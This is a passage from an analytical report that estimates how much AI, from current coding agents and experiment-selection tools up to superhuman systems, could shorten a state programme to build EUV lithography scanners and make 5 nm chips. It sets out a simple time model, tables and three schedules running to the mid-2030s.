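In the factory, engineers can print one layer and measure it within days, which answers many questions. But they have to send wafers through every manufacturing step to learn whether a whole chip works. The table allows for two to four of these full runs.

A scanner needs both mirrors and a source before anyone can assemble it, and wafers need a scanner. These steps therefore follow one another, and only the source tests drop out of the sum because they run alongside the polishing:

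- Shortest: 1.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 3 years
- Longest: 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 years

Going from a research machine to chips on sale would take at least three to six years, and reaching volume output would take another one to three. A state could build the plants earlier, but it would have to guess which equipment to install while the scanner's design was still changing.

Within each step, money helps most where the jobs don't depend on each other. Several teams can polish mirrors for different machines at the same time, and chemists can test hundreds of resists. More scanners would also speed up learning in the factory, because they expose more wafers a day. But each scanner needs its own set of mirrors.

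Parallel work is less useful when each experiment depends on the result of the last. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI models choose experiments, points out that in computing, a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while a bigger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. Similarly, if testing three collectors at once instead of one reduced the number of rounds from ten to five, engineers would need three times the equipment to halve their time.

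### A simple model

A short formula separates the two kinds of time:

total time = physical time / p + thinking time / s

Here p is how many times faster the physical work goes, mainly because the builder runs more of it in parallel, and s is how many times faster AI makes the thinking. The baseline is 12 years, the time from ASML's 2008 research machines to commercial 5 nm production. If thinking took 20% of that, the physical work took 9.6 years and the thinking 2.4. With AI that thinks ten times as fast and no change in the physical work:

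9.6 / 1 + 2.4 / 10 ≈ 9.8 years

The table gives the result in years for other values.

| Physical speed-up (p) | Thinking speed-up (s) | Thinking is 20% | Thinking is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.2 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| 2 | Unlimited | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Unlimited | 3.2 | 2.0 |

Once AI has made thinking ten times faster (s = 10), making it infinitely fast would save at most about seven more months. Doubling p instead would save 4.8 years if thinking is 20% of the baseline, and three years if it is 50%.

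For a builder that starts with neither advantage, the better investment depends on the share of thinking. Doubling p halves the physical time, and s = 10 removes nine-tenths of the thinking time. The two save almost the same amount when thinking takes 36% of the baseline:

- Doubling p: 12 × 0.64 / 2 ≈ 3.8 years saved
- s = 10: 12 × 0.36 × 0.9 ≈ 3.9 years saved

Above that share, fast AI is worth more than twice the physical speed.

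The physical floor limits how high p can be. At p = 3, the physical work would take 2 to 3.2 years, which is below the floor or barely above it. At p = 2, it would take 3 to 4.8 years, which is probably close to the best achievable with money alone. ASML spent part of its 12 years waiting for customers to order, so a state could raise p somewhat just by ordering early.

Nobody has measured how much of the work was thinking, but the history of the light source shows why 20% and 50% are both plausible. The San Diego team was stuck at about 80 watts for roughly a year because of stray light in its laser. The physics of that fault was well understood, so the team could have saved most of the year by thinking of it sooner. Thinking could not have shortened the collector tests in the same way, because nobody could know that a design lasted 35 days without running it that long.

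The share also has to be measured in calendar time, not working hours. If an engineer designs the next collector while the current one is still running, the design work doesn't lengthen the schedule, so an AI system that did it in a minute wouldn't save any time. The relevant share is therefore smaller than a survey of how engineers spend their time would suggest.

### AI in lithography software

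AI already helps engineers calculate the shapes to put on a lithography mask. Light spreads at the edges of these shapes, so a mask drawn exactly like the chip would print rounded corners and lines of the wrong width. Engineers distort the mask's shapes to compensate. A modern chip has trillions of shapes, and calculating the corrections, known as computational lithography, is the largest computing job in chipmaking.

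Nvidia, which makes most of the processors used for AI, sells software called cuLitho that runs the whole calculation on graphics processors and uses AI models in place of some of the slowest simulations. Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI*, report that it is up to 57 times faster than the production software that runs on ordinary processors. ("AC" stands for accelerated computing, and much of the gain comes from that rather than from AI.)

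Their work also illustrates the model above. Simulating the image often takes about half of the running time, so even infinitely fast simulation would only double the overall speed, an example of Amdahl's law. For a larger gain, Nvidia also had to speed up the geometry operations, such as finding where shapes overlap. These operations became 34 times faster on average.

The team used a little of the time it saved to make patterns print well even when slightly out of focus. The Belgian research centre IMEC then printed the resulting patterns on wafers. The process window, the range of focus and dose within which a pattern prints correctly, was 35% better than with conventional methods, and errors in edge position fell by 19%.

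A second builder could gain more from this than ASML does, because a wider process window makes a scanner with poor focus or an uneven dose more usable. Mask corrections can also offset some errors caused by mirror faults, such as the difference in width between isolated and closely packed lines printed on the American test stand. But they can't strengthen a weak beam or prevent breakdowns. Engineers also have to print and measure wafers before they can trust their models of a new scanner and resist, so the software can't replace the first machines.

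AI could be used more directly on the scanner's software. According to AI Futures Project, EUV machines depend on millions of lines of code, and coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs by themselves) could already help a builder with that code. The best figures on how such agents perform come from AI companies that use them in their own research.

For OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for tasks of different lengths:

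| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI says "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

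Some of this should carry over to a scanner. Monitoring a light source for signs of a drifting droplet or a clogging nozzle is similar to monitoring a training run, and catching faults early would raise availability. Control software is harder because it has only 20 microseconds to deal with each droplet, at 50,000 droplets a second, and an error can damage a machine that took months to build. Engineers need to test it on real hardware, which AI researchers rarely have to do.

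The cost would be no obstacle for a state. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day at list prices. If each of the 3,000 researchers whom Chinese media have linked to the EUV effort used as much on 250 working days a year:

3,000 × $2,400 × 250 = $1.8 billion a year

ASML spent more than twice that on research and development in 2025.

### Better choice of experiments

AI could shorten the physical work by helping engineers choose better experiments, because a team that learns more from each test needs fewer tests. Faster thinking alone would not shorten it. Jaffe and Sherburn set out to measure the ability to choose better experiments.

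The researchers wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting data to train a language model. A person or an AI model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent carried them out. Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics processor. At least two of 24 human experts tried each problem, and the best expert attempt was the standard for comparison. The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same results 2.3 times as fast, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

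If that advantage held for all the physical work on EUV, it would act like p = 2.3 and cut 9.6 years to about 4.2. There are good reasons to expect much less:

- Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. A single collector test in 2018 ran for 840 hours, 21 times the whole budget for one of their problems.
- Their estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.
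- Fewer experiments don't shorten the time it takes to put up a building, install a scanner or wait for wafers to pass through a factory.

AI's rate of improvement may matter more than its current level. Since December 2025 the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. But when Jaffe and Sherburn ignored speed and compared only the quality of the final results, they found no acceleration, with a doubling every 14.6 months. EUV needs both speed and quality. Making an adequate mirror quickly is useful, but if the machine needs a better mirror than anyone in the country has made, it won't work until the mirror's quality is high enough.

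Evidence from science as a whole suggests that present AI roughly doubles the speed of desk work. For Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), the company's economists analysed 207,000 research sessions. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026) reports their estimate that AI, used to the full, could take over 27 to 52% of the hours in a new study, with a median of 38%. If the remaining 62% took as long as before, the speed-up at the median would be:

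1 / 0.62 ≈ 1.6

The estimate is 1.96 for computer science and 2.02 for statistics. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the gain could eventually reach 16 times, but laboratory work holds back biology and chemistry.

Scientists who use OpenAI's products gave a similar figure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that about 250 of them thought the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. For a discovery that would take ten years without AI, 72% expected AI to save at least three years and 21.6% expected seven or more. These are hopes from people who had applied for extra access to the product, and both companies have an interest in large numbers. In the model, even infinitely fast AI can't save 30% of the time unless thinking takes up at least 30% of it or AI also speeds up the physical work.

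Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, give the best evidence of what happens when only the thinking speeds up. They surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested ideas. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output.

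The scientists came from online panels, so heavy users of AI may be over-represented, and few of them are likely to have worked on anything like a lithography machine. Still, an EUV team would probably run into the same problem sooner. A biologist with too many ideas can often order more samples, but a team with only one scanner has to wait for time on it.

### If AI surpasses human experts

Much larger gains are possible if AI becomes better than any human engineer. Jaffe and Sherburn refer to models of a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly becomes more capable by improving its own software, without more computers. They also put their results into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model. If their measure reflects real AI research and the trend continues, the model's median date for artificial superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028.

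An intelligence explosion would produce a great deal of thinking, but EUV also needs physical work. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could first make human workers much more productive by directing them, and then run robot factories that build more robots and factories. On this view, AI raises p as well as s.

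Such AI could give every technician expert advice at the workbench, so an EUV programme would depend less on the few people who have done the job before. It could search old test data for faults nobody noticed. It could also work on the source, optics, masks and resists at once and share each team's findings with the others, which is difficult now because of the secrecy around Huawei's teams. And it might find a simpler design than ASML's, for example by making an accelerator source practical.

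Experiments and supply chains could slow progress. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that discovery still depends on kinds of work that AI may not yet do well. A superhuman AI would be good at more of them, but mirrors would still need to be polished and collectors tested. An EUV scanner also has 100,000 parts from many specialised firms, and a general-purpose robot factory would need those firms' tools and materials before it could make the parts.

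The two sides differ most over simulation. If an AI system could predict how a droplet explodes, where the tin lands and how a coating ages, engineers would need only a few tests to confirm the answer. Past simulations of the source were not that accurate, and the source eventually converted more of the laser's energy than Banine's 2013 model allowed. Better models should come closer, but building them requires measurements of real plasmas and coatings. Hall notes that data for training models of complex experiments is hard to get.

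AI seems most promising for work on droplets and plasma, because each shot lasts much less than a second and a test rig can record millions of them in a day. It is least promising for slow wear, because a model needs examples of collectors that have aged for months, and a new builder has none.

Robots and automated laboratories could let researchers run more experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who builds AI research systems, told Hall that automated laboratories can handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. They can also be prohibitively expensive. Of the work on EUV, developing resists would suit them best. A machine could mix a resist, coat a sample, expose it and measure the lines around the clock, and even a source of a few watts would give enough light. Testing mirror coatings might also suit automation, since each sample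 is small and its reflectivity is easy to measure. Automating the assembly of scanners would be much harder, because each one involves thousands of different tasks and ASML builds only dozens a year.

AI that surpasses human experts seems likely to reduce the time spent thinking to almost nothing, but to have a much smaller effect on p. Within the first few years, p could plausibly about double through better-chosen experiments, fewer mistakes and more work in parallel. Larger gains would require robots that can build precision equipment, and those robots would take time to develop and produce.

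### Who would have the AI

ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf could use the same AI, probably to greater effect. ASML's customers have exposed millions of wafers on EUV scanners, and its engineers have years of records of worn-out sources and failed machines. An AI system would need this kind of data to predict wear.

Chinese developers also make capable AI models, so the programme would still have AI help if export controls cut off American ones. Jaffe and Sherburn tested three Chinese models (GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.5), none of which counted among the best available when it came out. A lag of some months would make little difference to a project that lasts a decade, but it could matter a great deal if AI improved very quickly and the leading companies kept their strongest systems to themselves.

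Faster progress at ASML doesn't delay a state that only wants to make working chips independently, because a scanner that would have been good enough in 2019 will still print 5 nm chips in 2035. ASML's progress does matter to a state that wants to match its rivals' chips or sell scanners abroad, because AI could bring forward the faster scanners ASML has planned for 2031.

A follower also has more to gain from AI than ASML in one respect, because it has to reproduce a machine whose principles are public, while ASML has to invent its next one. AI systems that have read every paper and patent on EUV could save a new team a lot of searching, but would help much less with unwritten procedures.

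### Three schedules

The schedules below start from the Shenzhen prototype in early 2025 and end when Chinese factories sell 5 nm chips made on Chinese EUV scanners. Each covers two cases, in which thinking takes either 20% or 50% of the 12-year baseline.

| Schedule | Physical speed-up (p) | Thinking speed-up (s) | Years from 2025 | Chips on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State programme | 0.8 to 1.5 | 1 | 9 to 14 | 2034 to 2039 |
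| State programme with current AI | 0.8 to 1.5 | 2 | 7 to 13 | 2032 to 2038 |
| Programme with AI beyond human experts from 2030 | 0.8 to 1.5, then 1 to 2 | 2, then 10 | 6 to 11 | 2031 to 2036 |

A p of 0.8 means that the physical work takes a quarter longer than it took ASML, because the builder's suppliers have less experience and some have to start from nothing. A p of 1.5 means that state orders and parallel work outweigh that handicap. For the **state programme**, the extremes are:

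- Fastest: 9.6 / 1.5 + 2.4 = 8.8 years
- Slowest: 9.6 / 0.8 + 2.4 = 14.4 years

This is slower than the six to ten years a determined funder might have needed after 2006, because that estimate assumed access to ASML's suppliers.

The schedule **with current AI** sets s at 2, in line with the estimates for desk work. This is generous, since those estimates are highest for statistics and computer science, and the programme has had such AI for only part of the time since 2025. AI then saves 1.2 years if thinking takes 20% of the baseline and three years if it takes half. Weak suppliers could add more time than AI saves, since the results for a p of 0.8 and a p of 1.5 differ by 5.6 years in the first case and 3.5 in the second.

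For the third schedule, **AI beyond human experts** arrives at the start of 2030, between the two median dates from the AI Futures Model. By then the programme has been working for five years at the pace of the second schedule. Only the remaining work speeds up:

- Fastest: five of 7 years' work is done, and the remaining 29% takes 0.29 × 3.6 ≈ 1 year
- Slowest: five of 13.2 years' work is done, and the remaining 62% takes 0.62 × 9.8 ≈ 6 years

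The fastest case leaves one year for the end of the work, which is only enough time for two full wafer cycles. It also assumes that the remaining work involves as much thinking as the work already done. The last steps happen mostly in factories, so they probably involve less, which makes dates near 2031 less likely.

If superhuman AI arrived in 2033 instead of 2030, the slow end of the range would move by less than a year, from early 2036 to late 2036, and the fast programme would already have finished without it. The AI would have a larger effect on a country that started later. Under the same assumptions, a builder that had just completed a research machine when such AI appeared would need about 4 to 10 years.

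All three ranges assume that the programme succeeds and that its government stays interested. They also exclude the time needed to reach volume output, which would probably be another one to three years.
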